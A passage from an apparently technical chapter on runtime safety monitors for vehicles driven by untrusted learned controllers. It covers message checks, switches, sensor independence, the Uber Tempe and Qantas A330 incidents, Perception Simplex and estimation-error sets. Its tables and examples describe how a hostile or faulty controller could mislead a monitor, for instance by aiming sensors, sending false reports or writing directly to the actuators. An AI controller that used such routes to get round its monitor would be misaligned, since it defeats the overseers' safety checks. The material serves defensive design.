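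In each cycle, the trusted side sends the controller the latest readings and a cycle number, then continues without waiting for a reply. The controller must write its message, including the same cycle number, into the shared memory before the next cycle starts. The table shows a normal message and a faulty one.

| Field | Size | Normal message | Faulty message | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and format codes | 2 bytes | 7 and 1 | 7 and 1 | Equal to the agreed values |
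| Cycle number | 2 bytes | 4,817 | 4,817 | Equal to the number last sent |
| Acceleration, in hundredths of 1 m/s² | 2 bytes | 100 | 1,000 | Between −500 and 300 |
| Checksum | 2 bytes | Correct | Correct | Matches the other fields |

The trusted side handles the normal message as follows.

1. The input manager copies the message into memory that the controller cannot reach.
2. It checks the four fields, and all of them pass.
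3. The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the obstacle is 20 m away. This is more than the trigger distance of 13.3 m, so the monitor accepts the command.
4. The switch takes the command of 1 m/s² from the same copy and sends it to the motor.

If the monitor and the switch instead read the shared memory separately, the controller could replace the command after the monitor had checked it.

The faulty message comes from a new version of the controller that writes acceleration in thousandths of a m/s². This message is also meant to request 1 m/s², but the input manager expects hundredths, so it reads the value as 10 m/s² and rejects the message. The checksum is correct because the message was transmitted without error.

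The safety argument depends on this range check, because the 13.3 m trigger distance assumes an acceleration of at most 3 m/s². If the motor could deliver 6 m/s² and nothing stopped the controller from commanding it, the vehicle would need 14.7 m. A gentler command of 0.25 m/s² from the same controller would pass every check, because the controller would write it as 250 and the input manager would read that as 2.5 m/s². The vehicle would drive badly but could still stop in time, since 2.5 m/s² is within the assumed limit.

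Whole numbers also avoid a problem with floating-point arithmetic. A neural network can output the special value "not a number", for which every comparison with a limit is false, so a check that rejects commands above 3 would let this value through.

The designer must decide in advance what happens when a message is missing, late or malformed. The simplest response is to switch to the recovery controller. A milder response is to treat the last accepted command as a new proposal for a cycle or two, then switch if no valid message has arrived. In this example, repeating the command needs no extra distance, because the monitor checks the latest readings each time and allows for any acceleration up to the limit.

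The late message never reaches the motor. If message 4,817 arrives after its deadline, the input manager already expects 4,818 and rejects it. At this rate, a two-byte message number repeats only after 55 minutes, compared with 13 seconds for a one-byte number.

More elaborate monitors need more information. Gatekeeper, which checks a series of future commands, might receive 20 accelerations instead of one. The message can still have a fixed length, but the designers have more to check with every added field.

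### Whether the command should go through the input manager

The working group that revised ASTM F3269 disagreed about where such checks belong. The draft architecture that Nagarajan and colleagues describe sent the untrusted controller's output directly to both the monitor and the switch, but the draft also barred the trusted components from using unassured data directly. At the time of their paper, the group was still discussing whether to send one or both of these signals through the input manager.

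The proposal would have let the input manager only condition the data and check them for consistency, not change the command. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers may instead build these checks into each component, as long as unassured data cannot corrupt the trusted parts.

Separate checks remove one step from the chain, but the monitor and switch must then interpret every message identically. If the monitor reads 1 m/s² and the switch reads 10 m/s², the monitor has approved a command that the vehicle never receives. Routing only one of the signals through the input manager carries the same risk. Routing both through it adds a dependency, but the monitor already depends on the input manager for sensor data. A single checked copy therefore seems the better choice for most designs.

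### When untrusted content is harmless

Designers may want the controller to send the monitor more than a command. A neural network that interprets camera images might report its confidence, an obstacle that the monitor's sensors missed, or an estimate of how slippery the road is.

Wan and colleagues give a condition under which the monitor can use such content. As in their separation theorem, the guarantee rests on the admitted set of actions. Let A be the set that the monitor certifies without help from the controller, and let S be any set that the controller suggests. If the monitor admits only actions in both sets, then

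A ∩ S ⊆ A.

Every admitted action is therefore still certified, no matter how wrong S is. Untrusted content can safely remove actions from the set, but it must never add any.

| The controller reports | Harmless use | Dangerous use |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Ignore it | Skip the check |
| Low confidence | Increase the trigger distance | None, if the distance can only increase |
| An object that the monitor has not detected | Add it to the obstacles | Let it replace an obstacle the monitor has detected |
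| That a detected object is only a plastic bag | Record it for later analysis | Remove the object from the obstacles |
| How well the brakes will grip | Use the lower of the reported and guaranteed values | Use the reported value whatever it is |

Suppose the brakes are guaranteed to decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s², but the controller reports 8 m/s². Using the reported value, the monitor would calculate a stopping distance of 6.25 m from 10 m/s, ignoring delays. The vehicle needs 10 m, so if it started braking 6.25 m from an obstacle, it would hit it at about 6.1 m/s. If the monitor uses the lower of the guaranteed and reported values, a false report of 8 m/s² has no effect, and a false report of 3 m/s² only makes the vehicle stop early.

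The rule on confidence is strict because a controller can report high confidence and still be wrong. High confidence may be a good sign on average, but the guarantee has to hold for every controller, including a hostile one that always reports full confidence.

Untrusted reports that can only shrink the admitted set can still cause false alarms. For example, a faulty controller could report obstacles everywhere and keep the vehicle stationary. Where sudden braking is dangerous, designers also need to limit how often and how abruptly these reports can make the vehicle brake.

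### One route to the actuators

The switch needs a single selection even when several monitors disagree. The draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe resolves these conflicts inside the overall safety monitor, but they note that other designers may put this decision in the switch. Either way, the designer must define a clear order of priority.

Nuclear plants use what the NRC calls a priority module, a close counterpart to the switch. The module receives commands from several sources and sends the one with the highest priority to a valve or pump. A safety command that puts the equipment in its safe state overrides all others.

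Some equipment has no single safe state. One valve in a reactor's auxiliary water supply has to be open in some emergencies and closed in others, so the NRC leaves the valve's priorities to specialists in that system. Vehicles can have the same problem. Braking is usually safe, but a car on a railway crossing should keep moving.

The NRC recommends testing a priority module with every possible combination of inputs. If its output also depends on past events, engineers should test every sequence of inputs or justify leaving some out. This is feasible for a small switch, such as one with four yes-or-no inputs: whether the command is valid, whether the monitor accepts it, whether the verdict arrived on time, and whether the conditions for handing back control hold. The switch also stores whether the recovery controller is in charge. These five bits allow 32 cases, and if the switch has no other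 memory, testing all 32 covers every sequence. The NRC does not require engineers to validate the design tools for a device tested this completely.

No command may reach the actuators without passing through the switch. If the untrusted controller can write directly to the actuators with probability p, Wan and colleagues put the probability of a violation at no less than p times the rate at which the controller chooses unsafe actions. Nothing limits that rate, so with a hostile controller, a maintenance connection accidentally open on one run in 1,000 could leave a risk of about one in 1,000 even if the monitor is perfect. A shared vehicle network can create the same problem, because the controller might send the brakes a message that appears to come from the switch.

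A person may need a separate way to take control. In one example from the ASTM draft, a learning autopilot for light aircraft, the pilot can take over by disengaging the autopilot or moving the control yoke. This second layer of recovery helps if the switch fails, but only if the pilot notices in time.

Several switches complicate the proof, because the theorem by Wan and colleagues covers one switch between the controller and the actuators. If separate monitors approve steering and braking, each command might be safe alone while the two together make the car skid. Designers can avoid this by checking the two commands together.

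### Handing control back

A switch that returns control to the untrusted controller as soon as the check passes can chatter. Suppose the vehicle reaches its 13.3 m trigger distance at 10 m/s and the brakes respond at once. After one 50 ms cycle of braking, it is 12.80 m from the obstacle and travelling at 9.75 m/s. The trigger distance at that speed is 12.72 m, so the check passes by 8 cm and the untrusted controller takes over again. If the vehicle then accelerates, the monitor has to intervene at the next check.

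Designers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for return than for takeover. For example, the switch might return control only after the distance has exceeded the trigger distance by at least 5 m for two seconds. It should also require several valid messages in a row, because a controller that has just restarted may send one good command and then stop. But a long wait reduces performance, as Jäger and colleagues found with their delivery robot.

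The trusted side has to decide whether a safety command can be reset. The NRC allows outside equipment to reset one only if the safety system can determine that the command has achieved its purpose. If that takes an operator's judgement, the reset has to come from inside the safety division, because the safety system cannot protect itself against a mistaken reset from outside. The priority module must also prevent outside commands from interrupting a protective action before it is complete.

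In the vehicle, the untrusted controller may therefore signal that it is ready to resume but cannot end the braking. A button on an ordinary touchscreen should not be able to end it either.

### Who may disable the monitor

Engineers sometimes have to switch off a monitor to repair or update it. The NRC lets an ordinary workstation bypass a safety function, or return it to service, only when the affected division has itself determined that this is acceptable. The workstation must never be able to suppress a safety function that is needed.

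Hardware, either a disconnected cable or a key-operated switch, should prevent a workstation from changing settings in more than one division at a time. The key switch may use simple logic circuits, but the NRC does not accept a software lock, which could fail along with the software it is meant to restrain.

A suitable rule for the vehicle would let engineers disable the monitor only with a physical key and only while the vehicle is parked. While the monitor is off, the switch should block every command from the untrusted learned controller, so that controller can't drive the vehicle if someone forgets to turn the monitor back on.

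An Uber test vehicle had almost the opposite arrangement. In March 2018, it was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake automatically. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this system was off whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control.

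Uber gave the investigators two reasons: the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brake unit had no rule for choosing between the systems' braking commands. The lack of a priority rule therefore helped remove an independent safeguard.

According to the board's 2019 report, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause then to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the system did not begin to slow the vehicle until about 0.2 seconds before impact. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

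Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations did not include interference from Uber's radar. The board nevertheless concluded that switching off the factory system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

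Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept the factory braking system on during automated driving. A simple priority rule would have worked, with the brake unit applying the harder of the two systems' braking commands. That would have allowed more false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid, but neither system could have cancelled the other's braking.

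## Giving the monitor its own trustworthy sensing

A narrow command interface keeps the untrusted controller from misleading the monitor through its messages. But the monitor also relies on sensors, and the controller can often affect what they measure or how software interprets the readings.

### Where the controller can interfere

A reading goes through several steps before it reaches the monitor. The sensor takes a measurement, and a driver, the software that operates the device, collects it and attaches the time. A filter removes noise and obvious errors, and an estimator combines the remaining readings into the state estimate. If the monitor has to know about obstacles, a detector also has to find them in the camera or lidar data. (Lidar measures distances with laser beams.)

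| Step | What the untrusted controller can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming the sensor | Turn a steerable camera or radar away from the obstacle | Fit a fixed sensor for the monitor, or let only trusted software steer, and treat any area not recently observed as occupied |
| Measuring | Turn or brake so hard that the reading sticks at the sensor's limit | Choose a sensor whose range exceeds anything the vehicle can do, and treat a reading at the limit as missing |
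| Driver | Change the sensor's settings or keep the device busy | Run the driver on the trusted side and send the controller a copy of the data |
| Time stamp | Change the clock, or mark an old reading as new | Stamp readings in the sensor or on arrival, with a clock that only trusted software can set |
| Filter | Overwrite readings in shared memory | Give the controller read-only access |
| Detector | Pass on the output of its own neural network, so that both sides miss the same person | Run a separate detector on the raw data |
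| Estimator | Report a command that the actuators are not carrying out | Use the measured actuator position, such as the brake pressure |

All of this can happen by accident. Suppose a gyroscope can measure turns of up to 100 degrees per second, and a clumsy manoeuvre spins the vehicle at 130. After one second the estimated heading is wrong by 30 degrees, and the error remains after the spin ends because the estimator calculates the heading by adding up the measured turns. A wrong time stamp is also harmful. If a reading is 100 ms older than its stamp suggests, a vehicle approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s is 1 m closer to it than the monitor calculates.

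Partitions and memory protection protect the driver, the clock and the shared memory, but aiming, saturation and false reports of the command remain problems even if the monitor has its own computer. Brat and Pai recommend that developers identify and manage every dependency between the monitor and the system it observes, and these physical dependencies are easy to overlook.

### A speed estimate that assumes the brakes are on

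Many estimators use the vehicle's commands to predict its motion and then correct the prediction with a measurement. For speed, one cycle of length Δt looks like this:

prediction = old estimate + u × Δt,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measured speed − prediction).

Here u is the estimator's value for the vehicle's acceleration. The gain K, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the measurement, and designers choose a small K if the speed sensor is noisy.

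Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections holds a steady 10 m/s, but a bug makes the controller report full braking at 5 m/s². Over each 50 ms cycle, the false report lowers the predicted speed by 0.25 m/s. If e is the true speed minus the estimate, and the speed sensor is exact, the error in the next cycle is (1 − K)(e + 0.25), which settles at 0.25 × (1 − K)/K.

| Time since the false report began | Estimate without a speed sensor (m/s) | Estimate with K = 0.1 (m/s) | Estimate with K = 0.5 (m/s) |
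|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| 1 s | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.75 |
| 2 s | 0 | 7.8 | 9.75 |

With K = 0.1, the estimate settles at 7.75 m/s. The monitor then calculates a trigger distance of 8.6 m instead of 13.3 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5.8 m/s, even though the speed sensor was correct throughout. With K = 0.5, the monitor triggers at 12.7 m and the vehicle stops 0.7 m short of the obstacle. But it has that margin only because it was not accelerating, and the trigger distance is supposed to allow for acceleration.

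The estimator could take the command from the switch instead, which would remove the effect of the false report. Its estimate would still be wrong if the switch ordered braking and the brakes did not respond. A pressure sensor in the brakes or an accelerometer covers both cases.

The error also shows up in the measured speed minus the predicted speed, which should average roughly zero but grows to 2.5 m/s with K = 0.1. A check that raises an alarm when this difference reaches 1 m/s would do so in the fifth cycle, when the estimate is only 0.9 m/s too low.

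### The input manager and consistency checks

Checks like this belong in the input manager. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the published successor to the draft of F3269, defines this manager as a function that takes in assured and unassured data, validates them, checks their consistency and passes only assured data to the other trusted parts. Something is assured if there is enough evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour.

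"Assured" therefore describes the evidence behind a source, and an assured sensor with a rare fault can still send wrong values. The input manager has to check the values as well as whether their source is assured. Brat and Pai add that each function must also receive the right input. For example, a correct altitude is useless or even harmful if it is labelled as a speed.

The simplest test is a range check, which rejects impossible values. A stronger test is what ASTM calls a dynamic consistency check, which compares independently measured quantities using a known model of their behavior. Suppose the vehicle brakes on ice and its wheels lock. The wheel sensor shows the speed falling from 10 m/s to zero in a tenth of a second, which would mean a deceleration of 100 m/s², but the accelerometer shows 1 m/s². Both sensors work and their values are within normal ranges, but comparing them reveals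 that the vehicle is sliding.

Comparing two sources can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the vehicle can always stop safely, the input manager can use the highest credible speed and the shortest credible distance. If it can't, the input manager needs a third source or a model good enough to rule out one of the two.

A satellite navigation receiver, for example, needs four satellites to work out its position and clock error. With a fifth, it can test whether the measured distances agree, and with a sixth it can usually tell which one is faulty. Brat and Pai count this technique, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, among the forms of runtime assurance that aviation already uses. They leave the choice of checks to applicants and regulators, whereas the ASTM standard suggests checking dynamic consistency.

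These checks work only if the quantities are independent. Comparing the controller's reported speed with the wheel sensor's reading is pointless if the controller got its figure from that sensor. A slow drift can also stay below the alarm threshold for a long time. The checks themselves are software, so they can contain faults too.

### The A330 upset near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet and threw people against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew, twelve people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to false sensor data and a filter that let the data through (*In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008*, 2011).

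The false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when they detect a high value. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit. Two minutes before the upset, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, which it marked as valid. It was probably labeling the value of one quantity as another.

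For most quantities, the flight computers used the middle one of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot drag far. They did not do so for the angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead, with these safeguards:

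1. They limited how quickly the average could change.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing the sensors or limiting the change.

The flaw was in the fourth rule. A first spike started the 1.2-second hold but ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended. Sensor 1 then showed 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 showed 2.3, and the computers accepted their average, about 26 degrees. The limit on the rate of change should have blocked this value, but instead it slowed the value's return to normal.

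Two protective functions responded, one against stalling and one against a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but his input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

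Besides its three sensors and three air data units, this aircraft had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the flawed rule. The channels did eventually disagree, because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, but the aircraft was already pitching down by then.

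The filter was therefore a single point of failure, even though it took readings from three separate sensors. A runtime monitor has the same weakness if one piece of software combines all its readings. The aircraft's protective functions also had no safe angle value to fall back on, because a value that was too high pushed the nose down in normal flight and one that was too low could have hidden a real stall.

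Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting another problem that flight tests had exposed before certification. According to the ATSB, Airbus's analysts considered several kinds of wrong data but not frequent spikes, which nobody had yet seen from such a unit. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a 2006 flight without disturbing the aircraft's path. In 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, the 2008 upset was the only case of its kind, a rate that met the certification requirement for a failure of that severity.

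The investigators advise designers to expect patterns of bad data that nobody has seen before, and to examine the inputs in every mode of operation, especially during transitions between modes. In this case the fault lay in the switch from the held value back to live data. They also mention that comparing pitch with angle of attack might have helped. That would have been a dynamic consistency check, because a 48-degree jump in angle of attack while the nose stayed level would mean that the aircraft's path had suddenly tilted 48 degrees downwards.

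According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), Airbus redesigned the filter so that wrong data from any single unit could not affect it. This requirement is much better than a list of known faults, because engineers can try to prove it for every possible sequence of values from one unit.

### Three ways to separate the sensing

A designer can separate the monitor's sensing from the controller's at three different points.

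| Design | What can still mislead the monitor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully separate sensors | Conditions that affect both sets, such as fog or radio jamming | More sensors, wiring and calibration |
| Shared raw sensors with a separate trusted estimator | A faulty, dirty or blinded sensor | A second processing chain, which can be simple |
| Shared perception with a trusted consistency check | Anything the shared network gets wrong in a consistent way | Very little |

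In the third design, the monitor might check that no object 20 m ahead vanishes between one image and the next. This check catches a network whose detections flicker but not one that never reports the object, so the design is too weak to support a safety argument by itself.

In the second design, the monitor and the controller no longer share perception errors, but they still share the sensor. Suppose a shared lidar fails dangerously and silently once in a million hours. Then M1, the shared-parts term in the earlier missed-hazard rate, is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the other term.

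Separate sensors reduce M1, but they help less if they are of the same type and sit side by side. Low sun that blinds one camera will also blind the one next to it, just as sideways flight could mislead both sensors on the right side of the A330. A different kind of sensor is usually better for the monitor than a second copy of the controller's.

### Rockets that track themselves

Rockets come closest to the first design. If a rocket leaves its permitted path, a flight termination system destroys it or cuts its engines before it can endanger people. Traditionally, officers on the ground tracked the rocket by radar and sent the command by radio. An autonomous system makes the decision on board, so it needs fewer ground stations and reacts faster.

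A presentation published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019), describes the autonomous system as an independent, self-contained subsystem. Otherwise, moving the decision on board could have made it depend on the rocket's guidance system, which may be what has failed. Redundant processors take data from redundant satellite-navigation and inertial sensors and apply rules set before launch. A study by the engineering company Astos Solutions for the European Space Agency includes the receivers, antennas, batteries and inertial sensors in its definition of the system, so anyone assessing the system has to assess them too.

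The rules often use the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. Suppose a rocket is flying level at a height of 20 km and a speed of 1,000 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, it would fall for about 64 seconds and land 64 km ahead. If the measured speed is 5% too low, the calculated point is 3.2 km short of the real one. Such an error could cause the monitor to miss a threat to a town or to destroy a healthy rocket.

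NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* reports that an early version of the system flew with two satellite-navigation receivers on a two-stage sounding rocket at White Sands Missile Range in April 2006. The second receiver protects against the failure of the first, but jamming could affect both. An inertial sensor is immune to jamming, but its errors grow with time, so the two kinds of sensor complement each other.

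Separate sensing is comparatively easy for a rocket because the monitor needs only position, speed and attitude. A road vehicle's monitor also has to find obstacles, which takes far more data and processing.

### Perception Simplex

Bansal, Kim and colleagues applied the second design to cars in *Perception Simplex* (2022). They started from a survey of fatal crashes under automated control. In all four crashes with a public investigation report, including the Uber crash in Tempe, the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

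The untrusted side of the design is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which detects objects with neural networks. The trusted side processes lidar data with an older geometric algorithm. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that Apollo has not reported and that the car might hit, the trusted side applies the brakes.

The algorithm processes each vertical column of laser points from the bottom up, treating the lowest point as ground. For each further point, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below. The slope stays near zero on a flat road and rises to 90 degrees on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

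The algorithm is simple enough to analyse. Bansal and colleagues prove that, on flat ground and without noise, it finds any upright obstacle that two beams hit, or that one beam hits if the resulting slope is steep enough. For instance, beams 0.3 degrees apart are 26 cm apart at a distance of 50 m, so two always hit an obstacle 52 cm tall. Bansal and colleagues then extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, gaps under vehicles and measurement noise.

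The result is a distance within which the algorithm must detect an obstacle of a given height, and this in turn sets a speed limit. If the car has D metres in which to stop, brakes at b and reacts after L seconds, its speed must not exceed

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL.

In their simulation, with an obstacle 0.75 m tall and braking at 7.5 m/s², the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes only about 21 m, although the lidar had a range of 100 m. Its 32 beams were more than a degree apart on average, so at longer distances too few of them were certain to hit the obstacle.

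They assumed a delay of 10 ms for this limit. The longest times they measured for the trusted side's two modules add up to 48 ms, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. A response time of 0.2 s, which also allows time for the sensor and the brakes, would lower it to 16.3 m/s.

They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were not too close for the roof lidar to detect. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector found 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the algorithm split in two, and concluded that it had missed nothing. The result is encouraging, but the same obstacles appear in many frames, so the sample is much smaller than it looks, and the final count depends on the researchers' own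 judgement.

In the simulated tests, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances while the researchers deleted that vehicle from Apollo's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked at full force from the start. Above it, more runs ended in a collision. The tests below the limit covered three speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) in the same basic scenario.

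The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, not a car that pulls out.
- The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and remove noise, and an error there could discard a real obstacle.
- Both sides use the same lidar. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts its range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
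- The trusted side releases the brakes as soon as Apollo reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits it.

The researchers defend the last choice with the example of a deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic or causing a worse crash, and the trusted side cannot judge whether it is. But the choice breaks the rule that untrusted information may only make a monitor more cautious. Perception Simplex protects against software that fails to detect an obstacle, but not against software that detects one and drives into it. A designer who wants both protections could keep the braking check from the earlier sections running on the trusted side's own list of obstacles.

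### Collision checkers on robotaxis

The robotaxi company Zoox has deployed a related design. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) describes an extra layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned path. It can intervene if it detects that the path is unsafe.

Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this collision avoidance system uses raw data from the vehicle's sensors and runs in parallel with the main software. That suggests the second design, with shared sensors and separate processing. Unlike the trusted side of Perception Simplex, the system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. It can therefore recognise more than a purely geometric detector, but a proof like the one for Perception Simplex would cover only its geometric part. Its networks may also fail in the same situations as those of the main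 software.

Mileage alone is weak evidence of how well such a checker works, because the checker matters only in rare situations. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox accepts this limit of its statistical measures and also keeps a set of avoidance tests in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver.

### Whether the monitor has to recognise what it sees

The usual objection to geometric detectors is that driving safely requires recognizing objects. A detector that uses only shape cannot distinguish a child from a post, and it may miss small debris or someone lying on the road.

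Bansal and colleagues reply that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. If the obstacles occupy the areas O₁, O₂ and so on, the car is safe as long as it stays outside their union. This condition is the same whether an area belongs to a pedestrian or a wall. They accept that recognition improves driving, for example by helping to predict movement, but leave recognition to the untrusted side.

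This is convincing for stationary obstacles, but the missing label is a problem for anything that might move. At 10 m/s, the example vehicle needs about 2.3 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.5 m. A monitor that can't tell people from posts has to assume that any post within 3.5 m of the vehicle's path could move into it, so it would brake constantly on a city street. At 5 m/s the distance shrinks to 2 m, so the designer can compensate for the lack of recognition by lowering the speed, but few passengers would accept driving that slowly everywhere.

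With beams 0.3 degrees apart, at least two beams are certain to hit an upright object 25 cm tall, roughly the height of a person lying down, from about 24 m away. The example vehicle can stop in that distance from 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). For debris 10 cm tall, the distance is 9.5 m and the speed is about 8 m/s. In clear air and on a flat road, a geometric monitor can therefore protect a person on the ground at ordinary city speeds. The car would have to drive very slowly to avoid hitting every brick, so a designer could reasonably leave bricks to the untrusted side if hitting one endangers nobody.

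Small but dangerous debris and people about to step out are the best reasons to add a learned detector that can only make the monitor more cautious. But some dangerous cases depend more on sensor coverage than on recognition. In May 2025, Zoox recalled its software because a vehicle that was stationary or barely moving could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a separate system would detect an impact and alert remote staff, but only after the vehicle had hit someone.

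A geometric check could help here without recognising anyone, by confirming that the space around the vehicle is empty before it moves off. The roof lidar in the Waymo recordings first meets the ground 6.7 m away, so the monitor would need additional sensors mounted low on every side to cover the space closer in. It would also have to keep a record of any object its sensors no longer detect, and keep the vehicle stationary until a sensor shows bare ground where the object was.

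## How much error in the state estimate the guarantee can bear

Even with its own working sensors, a monitor can only estimate the vehicle's distance and speed. Most estimators output a point estimate, one best value for each quantity. A monitor that uses these values without allowing for error can trigger too late.

Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.3 m/s in speed. When the estimate shows the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and just reaching its 13.3 m trigger distance, the vehicle could actually be 12.8 m from the obstacle and travelling at 10.3 m/s. In that case, if the untrusted controller accelerates during the 0.2 s response time, the vehicle needs 14.0 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

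In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle and a car steering round one, with 2,000 runs of each design. When the safety filter checked the point estimate against a recoverable set computed for a perfectly known state, the drone collided in 70.8% of runs and the car in 61.3%. The filter typically acted when the drone was 0.78 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, which was often too late. The simulated wind always pushed the drone in the worst direction, but the car faced no disturbance, so its collisions came from estimation error alone.

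### Checking every state in a set

A set-valued estimate gives all the states the system might be in. The monitor allows an action only if it is safe for every state in that set, as in the admission rule Wan and colleagues propose.

For the vehicle, this takes very little extra work. The required distance grows with speed, so the worst state in the set is the one with the shortest distance and the highest speed, and the monitor needs to check only that one. With τ = 0.2 s, the estimated distance at which it must trigger becomes

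0.5 + 10.3 × 0.2 + ½ × 3 × 0.2² + (10.3 + 0.6)²/10 = 14.5 m.

The errors therefore add 1.2 m to the original 13.3 m. The speed error accounts for 0.7 m of this, because a faster vehicle travels further both before the brakes act and while braking. At this speed, a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds as much as a distance error of 23 cm.

This calculation assumes that both errors can be at their worst at the same time. The trigger distance depends on the shape of the error set as well as its size. It falls to about 14.2 m if the estimator can guarantee that the two errors stay within an ellipse with the same half-widths.

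The set has to include every source of error. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of software that authorises robots' actions, lists perception uncertainty, delay, calibration evidence and signs that a scene is unfamiliar. A designer who has already counted a delay in the response time does not need to add it again here.

Other systems may have no single worst state. A control barrier function filter would then have to satisfy one constraint for each state in the set, and *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) notes that a continuous set produces infinitely many constraints. Designers need to reformulate the problem so that a solver can handle it.

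There may also be no command that is safe for every possible state. Suppose a lorry is following the vehicle, and the estimator cannot tell whether it is 3 m or 10 m behind. Hard braking might cause a rear collision, while gentle braking might not stop the vehicle before the obstacle. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a cautious controller may always end up in such a situation, even though these situations may make up only a small part of the safe set. The designer therefore has to show that the recovery controller works for the whole set of possible states, and that this set never grows too large for it.

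### Noise limits and confidence sets

One way to obtain the set is to guarantee a limit on each sensor's error. Suppose the range sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 m and the speed is certainly between 9.7 and 10.3 m/s.

1. The sensor reads 20 m, so the obstacle is between 19.5 and 20.5 m away.
2. In the next tenth of a second the vehicle covers 0.97 to 1.03 m, which leaves 18.47 to 19.53 m.
3. The sensor now reads 19.3 m, which means 18.8 to 19.8 m.
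4. Only distances from 18.8 to 19.53 m fit both readings.

The resulting set is 0.73 m wide, compared with 1 m for a single reading. If the two ranges did not overlap, a sensor would have exceeded its limit or the motion model would be wrong, and the monitor should treat the estimate as invalid. The set is certain to contain the true distance as long as the limits hold. The limits are hard to justify, because a sensor whose error stays within 0.5 m in every test may still exceed that limit when its lens is dirty.

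Where engineers cannot guarantee a limit on the estimation error, they can use a statistical confidence set. If each set contains the true state 95% of the time, a monitor that checks 20 times a second would use a set that misses the true state once a second on average. The risks add up over the cycles, as they do when the admission check relies on random sampling, so keeping the total below one in a million over an hour would require a risk of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in each cycle.

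Wan and colleagues instead recommend a confidence sequence, a series of sets with a single error probability for the whole run, which is the Γ in their safety bound. Known methods can construct one for some fixed unknown quantities, even when the controller influences which data arrive. A confidence sequence for a moving vehicle's state requires further assumptions about motion and noise, which must be included in the safety argument.

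A similar mistake can occur within one cycle. A drone's state often consists of 13 numbers: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and four for orientation. If an estimator gives a separate 95% interval for each number and the errors are independent, the probability that all 13 intervals contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals fixes this, even if the errors are related. Each interval must then be right 99.6% of the time. For normally distributed errors, this widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations on either side. A set designed for all 13 numbers together can be smaller than the one these intervals form.

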